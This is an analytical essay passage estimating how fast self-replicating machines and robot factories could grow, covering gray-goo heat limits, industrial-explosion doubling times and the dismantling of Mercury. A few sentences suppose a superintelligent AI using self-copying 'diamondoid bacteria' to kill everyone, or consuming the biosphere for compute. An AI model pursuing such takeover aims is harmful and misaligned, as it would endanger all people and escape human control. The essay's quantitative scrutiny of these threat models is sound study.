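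If a copy has to be complete before it starts work, the mass doubles only every 100 seconds, and reaching the final mass takes 109 doublings, or about three hours. Freitas expects real machines to work this way in most cases, so three hours is the better figure, though the constraints he adds matter far more than this difference.

### Distance and scarce elements

The two-hour figure assumes that there is food next to every machine at all times. But machines that start in one place have to travel. Freitas estimates the shortest time to cover the planet as

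time = √(Earth's surface area / number of starting sites) / speed

At 10 metres a second, about the average speed of the wind, he gets roughly 30 days from one site and six hours from 10,000 evenly spaced sites. (His figures are rounded. Half the Earth's circumference at that speed is 23 days.)

Self-copying machines can multiply exponentially only while they have plentiful inputs, somewhere to put the waste, room to spread and a low death rate, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004). On a flat surface, machines in the middle of a colony soon have neighbours on every side, and only those at the edge can still make copies. The population then grows with the square of time, which is far slower than exponential growth.

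Scarce elements could slow copying. The designs that Freitas examined contain 3.7% to 8% sulphur by weight, but the human body, his stand-in for living matter, contains only about 0.2%. A machine would have to process 19 to 41 times as much material to find enough, and he assumes copying would take longer by the same factor. In the worst case, a copy takes 4,100 seconds instead of 100, and the whole process takes three and a half to five days. The biosphere also contains only enough sulphur for between a tenth and a quarter of the final mass of machines, so the rest of the sulphur would have to come from soil, rock or seawater. However, this constraint depends on particular early designs, and it lengthens the process only from hours to days.

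### The thermal limit for the Earth's surface

Heat is a much stronger constraint. Building the machines takes energy, nearly all of which becomes heat. The thermal limit is the highest rate of conversion at which this heat can radiate away without destroying the machines or their feedstock. For replicators that consume living things, the feedstock is destroyed before the machines are. Living tissue boils at 100 °C and wood can catch fire at a little over 200 °C, while diamond survives to about 600 °C even in air.

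Freitas finds the limit by balancing the heat that the Earth's surface gains against the heat it radiates:

P_machines + P_sun = 4πR²εσT⁴

Here P_machines is the machines' waste heat in watts and P_sun is sunlight, 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts. R is the Earth's radius, T the surface temperature in kelvin and σ the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, which relates temperature to radiated power. The emissivity ε measures how well the surface radiates compared with a perfect black body, and Freitas sets it at 0.97. If the last doubling releases E joules, the shortest time it can take without exceeding a temperature T is

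t_last = E / (2.8 × 10⁷ × T⁴ − 1.75 × 10¹⁷)

With no machines, the equation gives an average temperature of 281 K, or 8 °C. The real average is about 15 °C, and the difference is mainly due to the greenhouse effect, which the equation leaves out. Its results are therefore best read as warming above 281 K.

The result depends heavily on how much energy the machines waste. Freitas mostly uses 100 million joules (100 MJ) per kilogram, which was Drexler's estimate for processes that nobody had designed to save energy. Drexler also thought that 0.1 MJ/kg was possible in theory, if almost every chemical step were reversible. No known design achieves this. Freitas's results for the length of the last doubling, converted from seconds, are:

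| Highest average temperature | At 100 MJ/kg | At 10 MJ/kg | At 0.1 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 285 K (4 °C of warming) | 19 months | 2 months | 14 hours |
| 300 K (19 °C of warming) | 4 months | 12 days | 3 hours |
| 373 K (water boils) | 12 days | 28 hours | 17 minutes |

The "20 months" in Freitas's abstract comes from the top left entry. The bottom right entry, about 1,000 seconds, is the shortest time the last doubling could take without boiling the biomass the machines are eating.

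In the 300 K case, the limit takes effect abruptly. At 100 MJ/kg, a kilogram of machines copying itself every 100 seconds gives off a million watts. The planet reaches 300 K when the machines weigh 5 × 10¹⁰ kilograms, or 0.001% of all living matter. By the simple growth formula, they reach that mass in under two hours. The remaining 17 doublings then take about seven months.

The last doublings are so slow because a fixed heat limit allows the machines to add only a fixed mass per day. Each doubling therefore takes twice as long as the one before, and all of them together take about twice as long as the last. Copying speed hardly matters by this stage, because machines that copied themselves ten times more slowly would reach the heat limit at ten times the mass and finish at almost the same date.

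The seven months cover everything after the machines reach the ceiling, while the 20 months cover only the last doubling, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Measured from when the machines reach the ceiling, the case with 4 °C of warming would take a little over three years.

Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, estimated how much heat machines could release while leaving the climate and living things roughly as they are. His "fairly liberal" estimate was 10¹⁵ watts, about fifty times what humanity uses today. At the power he expected nanomachines to need, this allows about 10¹¹ kilograms of working machines worldwide, or ten kilograms each for ten billion people. The same heat limit would apply to any industry on the Earth's surface, including robot factories of ordinary size. Builders who didn't care about the climate could release about fifty times more before the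 average temperature reached 300 K.

### Objections to the heat argument

Freitas concluded from these results that fast conversion would produce so much heat that satellites would detect it early, while slow conversion would leave plenty of time to respond. He recommended infrared monitoring of the whole planet, research into defences and an immediate international moratorium on building free-living artificial replicators.

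The cryptographer Hal Finney replied within weeks in *Freitas on Gray Goo* (Finney, 2000). He welcomed the numbers but thought the 20-month case absurd, since people would notice the loss of New York long before a change in the average temperature. He also objected to the figure of 100 MJ/kg, because plants already use less energy, about 38 MJ per kilogram of carbon, and writers on nanotechnology normally expect it to outperform biology. At 10 MJ/kg, the seven months would fall to about three weeks.

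Finney also objected that detecting a threat is not the same as stopping it. Freitas had argued that disabling a complicated machine takes less effort than building one, and had imagined some 10²¹ defensive machines that would check every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year. Finney found it odd to pair defenders this advanced with attackers less efficient than grass. He seems right. An argument that defenders will win when both sides have the same technology doesn't apply if one side, such as a superintelligent AI, gets it first.

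McCluskey (2000), in *New paper on Grey Goo problem*, questioned whether heat limits the machines' spread in the way Freitas supposed. Heat can move from places where the machines are consuming living matter to places where they have finished. Killing an organism also takes much less energy than turning it into more machines. If the machines converted a tenth of the living matter they reached and only broke up the rest, they would produce about a tenth of the heat and could spread about ten times as fast.

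Freitas's figures partly support both points. He calculates that burning the entire biosphere would release about 10²³ joules, which would warm the oceans and land by only 0.01 °C if it were spread evenly. But he argues that the heat would not spread in time, because pushing it through a centimetre of still air in three hours would take a temperature difference of 7,000 degrees. This is a good argument if the process takes hours, but it is weaker if the process takes weeks.

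Freitas considers machines that could kill living things without converting them into more machines. They would float in the air and use sunlight to build copies of themselves from its gases. He thinks they would be very difficult to make but possible in theory. If we ignore the time they would need to spread, they could block out the Sun in about two days, using well under 1% of the carbon in the air. Plants would already be in the dark by the time the machines shaded one another enough to slow their growth.

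The energy budget behind the seven-month figure also looks too large. At 100 MJ/kg, the last doubling in Freitas's table releases 5 × 10²³ joules, five times what he says burning the whole biosphere would yield. Since he rules out other stored sources as too scarce, the rest would have to come from sunlight. But his equation already includes all the sunlight as heat, so machines that run on it add no further heat. If the replicators could add at most 10²³ joules, they could release it in about three weeks without the temperature exceeding 300 K.

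More recent estimates of the biosphere's mass imply an even shorter delay. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) combined hundreds of studies and found about 5.5 × 10¹⁴ kilograms of carbon in living things, half of Freitas's figure, though the estimate is uncertain by a factor of 1.7. Including water, life weighs about 2.2 trillion tonnes, compared with the 5 trillion Freitas assumed, according to research by Elhacham and colleagues that Scientific American reported in 2020.

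Halving the final mass takes only about a minute off the two-hour estimate, but it greatly affects the heat. The dry weight of all life is about twice the weight of its carbon, or 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kilograms. If it burns like wood, it contains about 2 × 10²² joules, which the planet could shed in under five days at 300 K. If building the machines takes 100 MJ/kg, that energy could convert less than half of the carbon. Converting the rest would take about two more months, based on Freitas's estimate of the sunlight that machines could collect on land.

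So the wind would probably delay machines that start in one place for longer than the heat would. *Observational Signatures of Self-Destructive Civilisations* (Stevens, Forgan and O'Malley James, 2015), an astronomy paper on how dead civilisations might look from a distance, infers from Freitas's work that the conversion could take as little as a few weeks. That is a fairer summary of that work than 20 months. A few weeks is longer than Drexler's "days", but still too short for anyone to invent a defence after the process has begun.

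### Why rock is a poor target

Living matter supplies both carbon and fuel, which are scarce in rock. The Earth's crust contains about 0.03% carbon by weight, compared with 23% for living things. Replicators made of silicon, aluminium or iron, which are common in rock, would avoid the carbon shortage but would still need power.

Most rock has already combined with all the oxygen it can, so nanomachines couldn't burn it for energy. Natural radioactivity in the crust provides at most about 3 × 10⁻⁷ watts per cubic metre, while Freitas says nanomachine designs need 10⁵ or more. The heat rising from the Earth's interior is only 0.05 watts per square metre at the surface. Sunlight is the remaining source, but it doesn't reach below the surface.

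The supply of sunlight would prevent rock-eating replicators from converting the crust quickly. Freitas estimates that such machines could collect about 6 × 10¹⁵ watts if they covered all the land. If they used 100 MJ per kilogram, they would need at least 2.6 years to match the mass he assumed for all living things, and by then they would have converted the top centimetre of the continents. Reaching a depth of one metre at the same rate would take more than two centuries, compared with a minimum of about one year for machines that caught all the Earth's sunlight and wasted none of it.

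### Whether such machines could exist

None of this arithmetic is evidence that anyone could build the machines. The best-known dispute about that was between Drexler and the chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the discovery of buckminsterfullerene, a cage-shaped molecule of carbon. In *Scientific American* in 2001, Smalley raised two problems:

- **Fat fingers:** Controlling a reaction means controlling every atom near it. This would take several manipulators, and they would not all fit into so small a space.
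- **Sticky fingers:** Atoms would bond to the manipulator and refuse to let go.

Drexler replied that his machines would hold reactive molecules and bring them together, much as enzymes do, and that he had never proposed fingers that pick up single atoms. Ribosomes, which assemble proteins in cells, already build complicated molecules step by step from instructions.

When the two men debated again in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003, Smalley focused on this comparison. He argued that enzymes and ribosomes work in water, and that chemistry in water can't make materials such as steel or crystalline silicon. He also asked what chemistry Drexler's machines would use if they didn't work like enzymes, since pushing two molecules together doesn't make them react as intended. Drexler referred him to the calculations in his technical book, *Nanosystems* (1992).

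Smalley's argument about fingers did not address what Drexler had proposed, but his question about chemistry was a good one that only experiments could answer. In 2006 the US National Research Council similarly found that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency that such manufacturing would eventually reach, and recommended experiments.

Few experiments followed. In 2008 Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, obtained public funding to test proposals by Freitas and Ralph Merkle for building diamond one step at a time. The project published no demonstration of diamond built this way.

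The argument returned with concerns about AI. In 2022 Yudkowsky gave "diamondoid bacteria", which would live on sunlight and air, as one means by which a superintelligence could kill everyone. They closely resemble the floating machines that Freitas had considered. In 2023 a computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the idea on the Effective Altruism Forum and found no scientific literature on "diamondoid bacteria". Research on building with diamond had produced mostly simulations and had nearly died out. The closest experiments took place in a vacuum, often at very low temperatures, whereas a free-living machine would have to do its chemistry in air and water, surrounded by molecules that could react with its tools.

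Defenders of the scenario mainly reply that slow progress by a handful of poorly funded people is weak evidence about what a far better designer could do, and that the danger doesn't depend on diamond. Bacteria are already machines this small that copy themselves from raw materials, and it would be surprising if evolution had found the best possible design.

Bacteria are also evidence against gray goo. In more than three billion years, none has evolved to eat everything, because defences, competitors and nutrient shortages have always held them back. An engineer could use materials that evolution never tried, but a machine made from them would still have to digest thousands of different substances, many of which evolved to be hard to digest.

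Laboratories can now place individual atoms, but only on a tiny scale. In 2025 the Australian company Silicon Quantum Computing published an 11-qubit quantum processor that uses nine phosphorus atoms in silicon, positioned using a scanning tunnelling microscope, whose needle can image and move single atoms. The same year, researchers at the Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies reported using molecules fixed to a surface to pull single hydrogen atoms off a microscope's tip. This is a step towards the chemistry that Smalley asked about. But Freitas's smallest replicator has 70 million atoms, nearly all of which must be in the right place, and it must assemble another 70 million in 100 seconds.

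Progress with proteins has been much faster. In 2025 David Baker's laboratory in Seattle reported working enzymes that it had designed from scratch with the help of AI. Drexler has long seen designed proteins as a possible first step towards harder materials, though nobody has demonstrated the later steps.

The evidence supports titotal's view of how far away the technology is, but doesn't settle whether it is possible. An AI that was brilliant at chemistry could greatly shorten the search for a design. It would still need experiments to find out which reactions work, and somebody would have to build the equipment for them.

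### Factories without free-living replicators

By 2004 Drexler himself thought that gray goo had become a distraction. That year he and Chris Phoenix published *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, which argued that molecular manufacturing is simpler and more efficient with systems that don't copy themselves. Drexler (2004) summarized this argument for a wider audience in *You have been 'grey gooed'*. Stevens and colleagues explain that Phoenix and Drexler preferred production directed by a central computer to fully independent machines, because it would probably be safer and cheaper.

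A free-living replicator has to carry its own instructions, find its own food and cope with whatever it meets, all of which add mass and slow it down. A factory supplied with purified chemicals and power can do without these abilities. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* makes a similar case for keeping replicators inside a controlled factory, where they can make simpler and tougher products that do not replicate. Medical devices used inside the body, for example, should never be able to copy themselves.

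This makes an accident much less likely, since no manufacturer would have a commercial reason to build anything like gray goo. It doesn't protect against someone who wants to destroy the biosphere, and Stevens and colleagues list weapons as the remaining risk.

An AI that wanted as much computing power as possible would gain relatively little from consuming the biosphere. Living things make up less than one part in two billion of the Earth's mass. Freitas's table lists about 20 times as much carbon in coal, and nearly 70 times as much dissolved in the oceans, as Bar-On and colleagues find in all living things. All the energy stored in living matter, some 2 × 10²² joules, equals about a day and a half of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

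An AI with those aims would gain little by consuming forests. If molecular manufacturing works, the AI would more plausibly use it in factories, as a late stage of industrial growth. The main danger to living things would then be that the factories would take land and sunlight from them and raise temperatures.

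## Robot factories that build more robot factories

Factories of ordinary size could also multiply, without molecular machinery. In an industrial explosion, physical production grows faster and faster once robots and factories can build more robots and factories without human labour. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) set out the idea in *The Industrial Explosion*, a Forethought paper they call a rough research note. No single robot would have to copy itself. Factories would make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, and only the whole collection would copy itself.

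### Three stages, starting after the intelligence explosion

Davidson and Hadshar expect physical growth to start later than growth in AI capability because physical work is harder to automate. AI research happens on computers and leaves plenty of records to train on, while data about physical tasks is expensive to collect.

They also expect robots to improve and multiply more slowly than AI. AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, and the computing power that a dollar buys doubles about every two years, but they guess that robot technology takes one to four years to double. A company that trains a powerful AI system can run millions of copies at once, but it would need years to manufacture millions of robots, even with a perfect design.

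In the first stage, AI directs human workers. It could watch them through cameras and microphones, advise each one in real time and reorganise whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this would make individual workers about twice as productive and organisations about three times as productive. Office workers moving into manual jobs would double the workforce. These gains multiply to 12, which they round to 10.

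Tenfold looks high. The first two gains overlap, because well-run firms are productive partly because they get more out of each worker. Doubling the number of workers also doesn't double output if they have to share the same machines. In any case, the gain comes only once, since there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

In the second stage, robots take over the remaining physical work and growth can become self-reinforcing. The last stage is nanotechnology, if it is feasible.

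### How long the first doubling takes

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the initial doubling time in two ways. One compares what manufacturers produce in a year with the value of their buildings and equipment. At current rates, a dollar of manufacturing capital takes about two years to produce a dollar of new value. (Their note appears to give the underlying figures in billions of dollars, but it must mean trillions, since US manufacturing adds between two and three trillion dollars of value a year. The ratio is the same.) They think better management by AI could cut the time by a factor of two to four, so they estimate a doubling time of a year or less.

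The other estimate asks how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself:

1. A manual worker in the US earns about $40,000 a year.
2. A robot could work three times as many hours, at twice the average productivity, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year.
3. If it costs $100,000 to make, it pays for itself in five months.

The $100,000 includes only a small share of the cost of the factory, which today's owners spread over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubled every five months, most of the factories would have to be new, and each would have to earn back its cost within months. In the worst case, the whole price of a robot is factory cost. With a doubling time of T months, the price would then rise by a factor of 120/T, and the payback time would rise from 5 months to 5 × 120/T months. Setting this equal to T gives a doubling time of about 24 months. If only half the price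 is factory cost, the doubling time is about 19 months. Davidson and Hadshar likewise correct their figure to one to two years, and then halve it because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are now part of the price.

The main text puts the first doubling "on the order of a year", but the appendix ends with "a few years".

Binder (2026), in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, offers a much more careful calculation, which helps to explain the difference. Damon Binder, a physicist who works for the funder Coefficient Giving, used the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 398 industries buys from the others. He assumed that robots and computers do all the work and that technology otherwise stays as it is. If nobody consumes anything and every industry grows at the same rate g, then

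x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the output of each industry. For each dollar of an industry's output, A gives the materials and services it uses up, D gives the replacements for worn-out equipment, and B gives the equipment and buildings it needs. Solving the equation gives the fastest growth rate the economy can sustain and the mix of industries that achieves it. Machinery, for example, would rise from 1% of output to 17%.

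Binder then adds the obstacles one at a time. Converted from his growth rates, the doubling times are:

| Costs included so far | Factories on wartime shifts | Factories that never stop |
|---|---|---|
| None (labour is free) | 10 months | 6 months |
| Robots and computers | 11 months | 7 months |
| Poorer ores and replacing fossil fuels | 12 months | 7 months |
| Construction and delivery delays | 14 months | 9 months |
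| Some output goes to consumers | 26 months | 15 months |

The doubling time depends little on the price of robots, because most of the capital is in buildings, machinery and metalworks, whether people or robots operate them. Binder assumes $30,000 per robot, less than a third of Forethought's figure, but if robots and computing cost ten times as much, the economy would still double in about 18 months, before accounting for the later obstacles.

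These figures describe an economy that already has the right mix of industries, but today's economy has far too many shops and offices and too few machine tools. In Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, overall production takes several years to double once AI can do all human work, while electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. A year is therefore a fair estimate of the doubling time for a mature robot economy, and a few years for the first doubling of industry as it exists now.

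Existing methods might allow somewhat faster growth. The third part of Binder's series removes offices and driver's cabs, replaces durable machines with cheap ones that wear out sooner, and brings back older techniques that used more workers and less equipment. With these changes, the doubling time falls to between four and eight months. Binder acknowledges that some of this relies on shaky extrapolation, but the case for removing offices is hard to dispute.

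### Robot production in 2026

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, estimates that manufacturers made only about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Production has been doubling every six months, but from almost nothing, and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity. Growth is much slower for robotic arms, which factories have used for decades. About 570,000 were made in 2025, and at the recent rate production takes eight years to double.

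Denain and Rivière ask what would happen if robots suddenly became good enough to do most manual work. They look at past emergencies such as the Second World War, when US fighter production went from growing by a factor of 1.25 a year to growing by a factor of 2.8. They find that cameras and batteries are plentiful, but a humanoid needs 20 to 40 precision gearboxes, and current world output would be enough for at most about 500,000 humanoids a year. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China if money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries.

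Denain and Rivière think that if the surge in demand came at the end of 2027, factories could be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Even ten million a year is few compared with the world's more than three billion workers. But Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary people run the expansion and leave out robots that build robots, so their figures describe the years before an industrial explosion.

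Power would not limit the number of robots at first. At Binder's figure of about one kilowatt each, ten million robots would use ten gigawatts, less than one per cent of the world's electricity, but a billion would use more than a quarter of it.

Chips are a more serious concern. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* argued that the most advanced chip factories might be the main bottleneck because they are so complex and slow to build. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital such an economy needs, and that it can make up for long delays by starting more factories earlier. His answer depends on how much computing it takes to match a human brain. At the estimate he uses, one server costing $425,000, including its share of the data centre, replaces more than a hundred workers. But that estimate is uncertain by a factor of about a hundred in either direction. At the high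 end, a server would replace only one or two workers, and its chips would cost far more than the robot bodies needed to replace them.

### From yearly doublings to daily ones

A fixed doubling time of one year would be fast by historical standards, but in an explosion the doubling time would have to shrink. Davidson and Hadshar derive this acceleration from experience curves, which relate a product's cost to its cumulative production. In the hardware industries they cite, costs halve after 1 to 2.5 doublings of cumulative production. Halving costs takes 2 to 10 doublings in energy industries and about 3 in the economy as a whole.

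If a robot becomes half as expensive to build, the same workforce of robots can build new ones twice as fast. Davidson and Hadshar therefore expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings of the stock. They start from 10⁵ humanoid robots, a generous count of all those made so far, and stop at 10¹⁴, the most they think the Earth could power. That is 30 doublings. If the first takes a year:

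| Growth rate doubles after every | Total time | Last doubling takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 doubling | 2 years | 0.06 seconds |
| 3 doublings | 6 years | 17 hours |
| 5 doublings | 10 years | 11 days |

The total time is about 2 × n × the first doubling time, where n is the number in the left-hand column, because each group of n doublings takes half as long as the group before. The early doublings take up nearly all of that time, so even if robots could eventually double in number within hours, reaching that speed would take years.

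People living through those six years, however, would see almost all of the growth come suddenly, near the end. In the middle row, there are still only about 50 million robots after five and a quarter years, and the number then grows to 100 trillion in the last nine months.

The 0.06 seconds in the top row is obviously impossible, and the 17 hours is doubtful too. Humanoid robots are new and have many doublings of experience ahead of them, while steelworks and power stations have already been through most of theirs. World energy use would have to double only nine times to reach the 10¹⁶ watts that Davidson and Hadshar take as their limit. With the middle rule and a first doubling of one year, those nine doublings take just over five years, but each of the last three still takes three months. Robots can't double every day if the power stations they depend on take three months to double. Davidson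 and Hadshar themselves note that a type of capital with a worse experience curve and no substitute could hold back everything else.

Energy seems to be that type of capital. It is the tightest bottleneck with current technology, according to the fourth part of Binder's series. A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* pointed out that a solar panel takes one to four years to generate the energy needed to make another, and concluded that a solar-powered factory could not copy itself in less than a year. That is slightly too strict, because new panels start contributing as soon as they are up. If a panel took one year to generate that energy, doubling would be possible in about eight months. Another commenter replied that plants such as duckweed collect sunlight and double within days, so the limit applies to today's panels and not to solar power in general.

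Construction delays get in the way even if machines become extremely productive. Binder shows this with a simple model, in which g is the growth rate, a is what it would be without delays, and τ is the time between producing a piece of equipment and putting it to use:

g = a × e^(−gτ)

The delay before new equipment starts producing has little effect on growth when it is much shorter than the doubling time, but it becomes the main limit when it is longer. Suppose the delay is two months, about what Binder expects for buildings that robots put up in three to six months. To double every week, industry would then have to produce its own value in new equipment every 35 minutes. Concrete needs time to harden and chip factories need time to correct their errors, so weekly doubling would require a kind of industry that does without large buildings.

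Making everything smaller might be one way to shorten the doubling time. An engineer commenting on Binder's series estimated that many processes run five times faster in a machine shop five times smaller, and calculated a doubling time of about five weeks. Ovens and electric motors don't follow this rule, and somebody would still have to use the tiny factories to make full-sized goods.

### What animals can tell us about the limit

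Davidson and Hadshar look to biology to estimate the highest possible speed of growth. Some bacteria double within hours, but they are too simple to build a modern economy. Fruit flies have brains, and their numbers can double in days in good conditions. Rats are stronger and more intelligent, and their numbers can double in about six weeks.

Davidson and Hadshar presented this as an upper bound on the speed of growth. A reader objected that there was no reason for evolution to have produced the fastest possible design, just as the cheetah's speed is not a limit for vehicles. One of the pair agreed, and added that the true limit could also be slower, because a fruit fly can't build a chip factory. The doubling has to include the whole set of machines that makes all the other machines, and no animal does anything comparable.

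Animals also start from far better materials. Their food already contains amino acids and other complicated molecules, whereas industry has to extract metals from rock. One commenter estimated the energy required at around 1 million joules per kilogram for animals and 100 million for industry. Plants lack this advantage, yet duckweed still doubles in 1.3 to 4.5 days. However, it gets everything it needs from air, water and dissolved salts, so it doesn't have to refine metals such as aluminium.

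Size matters as well. Freitas and Merkle collected data on 126 species and nine artificial replicators, some of them only designs, and found that

replication time = 1.78 × 10⁷ × M^(1/4)

in seconds, where M is the mass in kilograms. For a fruit fly weighing a milligram this gives about six days, and for a 100-kilogram machine about 21 months. The second figure is close to the estimates for robots, though a line drawn mostly through animals is weak evidence about factories.

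Davidson and Hadshar attribute the advantage of small machines to their large surface area relative to their volume, which lets them absorb material quickly. The commenter who compared the energy costs replied that this works only while the machines are spread out. Once they pile up, they block one another's supplies and trap one another's heat, and the pile behaves like one large object. The 1.1 trillion tonnes of things people have already built would cover the Earth about a millimetre deep (the commenter wrote a centimetre, which is too much). Ten more doublings would make the layer about a metre deep. The objection therefore matters little for the first few doublings but becomes strong by the time industry covers the planet.

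### How much industry the Earth can power

Davidson and Hadshar expect energy to run out before raw materials. They get a ceiling of 10¹⁴ robots by assuming that each robot uses 100 watts, like a human body, and that together the robots get 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth, or 10¹⁶ watts. At Binder's one kilowatt per robot, the ceiling would be ten times lower, and the robot population would reach it only about three doublings sooner.

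Five per cent would require more area than the continents provide. Each square metre of ground receives roughly 180 watts of sunlight, averaged over day and night. Panels that turn a fifth of this into electricity would have to cover 2.8 × 10¹⁴ square metres to supply 10¹⁶ watts, nearly twice the Earth's land area. The builders would need either much better panels or a large part of the oceans to put them on.

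Solar power heats the Earth less than nuclear or fusion power does, because most of the energy would have warmed the Earth anyway. Panels add heat only to the extent that they are darker than what they cover. Nuclear and fusion plants add new heat, and 10¹⁶ watts of it would warm the surface by about 6 °C. An industry that produced as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun would raise the average temperature to around 85 °C. Davidson and Hadshar write that the planet would become uninhabitable if industry produced significantly more energy than the Sun delivers, but that limit is far too high.

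An expansion that left most of the living world alone would have to stop much earlier. Solar panels on 5% of the land would supply about 2.7 × 10¹⁴ watts, about 14 times what humanity uses now and less than four doublings from today's level. Further growth would require industry to take over more land and sea, heat the planet or move into space. At one doubling a year, the conflict over land would begin within about four years of the robot economy reaching full speed.

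### Mines, missing tasks and customers

One critic of *The Industrial Explosion* objected that factories need raw materials to build more factories. A new mine typically takes more than ten years from exploration to a decision to build, then nearly two years of planning and permits, and 2.6 years of construction. A co-author replied that robots could still double every year despite a three-year wait for mines, but each round of mines would have to be eight times as large as the last. The co-author considered this affordable because mines are a small part of the economy.

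Binder's numbers support the reply. Mining is only about 1% of output, and the costs he expects from poorer metal ores would lower the annual growth rate of 0.79 by only about 0.02. Oil is a tighter limit, because building an economy four times as large by today's methods would use up most of the remaining reserves. Switching to solar or nuclear power would let growth continue, with a doubling time of around a year and a half.

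How much people consume affects the rob
 doubling time more than the supply of any mineral does. Forethought's estimates assume that the robot economy reinvests everything it makes. Today people consume about 80% of output, and one author agreed that if this continued, the number of robots would take five times as long to double, so a doubling time of one year would become five.

Economists usually expect much less than any of this. Binder cites a Nobel laureate's analysis which found that AI would add about 1% to US output over ten years, and objects that it effectively assumed AI would stay at its 2023 level. He argues that forecasts of slow growth amount to forecasts that full automation won't happen. He may be right, but that also means his own result isn't evidence about whether full automation will happen.

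Some tasks might still require people. If these made up one task in twenty, Binder says, production could still grow twentyfold, because workers freed from the other nineteen could move to the remaining one. This assumes that the workers can learn it and that adding people speeds it up. Twentyfold growth is a little over four doublings, and growth beyond that would require automating the remaining tasks.

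Epoch AI has studied explosive growth more broadly, defining it as growth about ten times faster than today's. In a 2023 review, its researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu considered nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks. They thought most were unlikely to be decisive, but warned against high confidence that explosive growth would happen. Carl Shulman, an independent researcher whom Binder counts among those closer to AI development, expects far more radical change than most economists do. Binder's doubling time of about a year agrees with several earlier estimates that assume full automation, including one from Epoch AI in 2025.

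A reader of Binder's series questioned whether there would be demand for so much output, asking who would buy a car every other day. Bringing everyone up to the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's production, so ordinary demand could account for the first three or four doublings. Further growth would require demand with no natural limit, such as for weapons, computing power or material for projects in space.

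### Whether anyone would stop it

All these growth rates assume that governments allow the factories to be built. Binder excludes the time spent on permits from his estimates of construction delays. An Effective Altruism Forum user who shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, commented that Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

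Binder argues, much as Vinge did about AI, that a ban would only move the factories elsewhere, to another US state or a country such as China. If production doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the output and roughly the same advantage in making weapons.

There is pressure to compete, but factories are easier to control than software because they take months to build, need power lines and ports, and are visible to satellites. An agreement to limit them would also have more time to work, since the first doubling of industry would take years.

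## Taking Mercury apart to surround the Sun with collectors

An industry that outgrew the Earth could expand by collecting sunlight in space, but the collectors would require a great deal of material close to the Sun. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, calculated how quickly machines could get that material from Mercury. The journal version cuts the calculation to a paragraph, so most of it appears only in the preprint.

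They call their method exploratory engineering, which means asking what known physics allows and what future engineers could plausibly achieve. They expected self-copying machines and AI to arrive at some point in the next few millennia, so their result estimates how long the project would take once started, without forecasting when that would be.

The "six hours" in the title is how long a finished Dyson swarm would have to run to launch about 1.5 billion fusion-powered probes, two for each galaxy they could reach. It doesn't include the time needed to take Mercury apart, though people sometimes read it that way. The probes are the slowest of four designs, and the six-hour figure assumes that the self-copying machine each one delivers weighs only 30 grams. With a 500-tonne machine, the launches would take up to 11,400 years.

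### Mining, launching and reinvesting

The plan is a loop. Machines on Mercury mine rock and throw it into space, other machines turn it into collectors, and the collectors beam power back to Mercury for more mining. Armstrong and Sandberg make five assumptions:

1. The first source of power is one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
2. A third of the sunlight that reaches a collector arrives at the mines as usable power.
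3. A tenth of that power lifts material into space. The rest goes into breaking chemical bonds and refining, or is lost.
4. It takes five years to turn mined material into collectors and place them in orbit.
5. Half of the planet is suitable for making collectors.

Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun, would provide 3.92 kilograms per square metre. That is enough for a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick, which "Eternity in six hours" describes as ample for the collectors.

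Growth is fast because, in five years, the first square kilometre of collectors launches enough material for about 670 more. Sunlight at Mercury's distance delivers about 9,000 watts per square metre, so that square kilometre supplies 3 billion watts of usable power, of which 300 million go into lifting material off the planet. Each kilogram needs about 9 million joules to escape Mercury's gravity, so the machines launch 33 kilograms a second, half of which becomes collectors.

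The five years are therefore a delay, not a doubling time. A swarm that doubled every five years would grow only about 75-fold in 31 years. To grow from one square kilometre to 4.2 × 10¹⁶ square kilometres, it has to double 55 times.

The actual doubling time follows from the equation Binder used for construction delays on Earth, g = a × e^(−gτ), where g is the growth rate, a is the growth rate without any delay, and τ is the delay, here five years. We can estimate a from the average energy needed to lift a kilogram over the whole job, which is 5.5 million joules because gravity weakens as the planet shrinks. At that average, a collector could supply enough energy in a year to lift about 220 others, so a is about 220 per year. Solving for g gives a doubling time of about eight months.

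Fifty-five doublings take 36 years and the slow start adds nearly two, so the last collectors reach their orbits after nearly 38 years. Mercury is gone five years before that, after about 33 years in this simplified calculation. In Armstrong and Sandberg's simulation it takes 31 years and 85 days, and most of the mass leaves in the last four years. In the simplified calculation, more than half leaves in the last year. In both cases the swarm would take another five years to complete, because only about half a per cent of the collectors would be working when the last of Mercury left the ground.

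Changing the delay has a large effect:

| Time to make and place collectors | Doubling time of the swarm | Mercury is gone after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 14 months | 58 years |
| 5 years | 8 months | 33 years |
| 1 year | 2 months | 9 years |
| 1 month | 10 days | 17 months |

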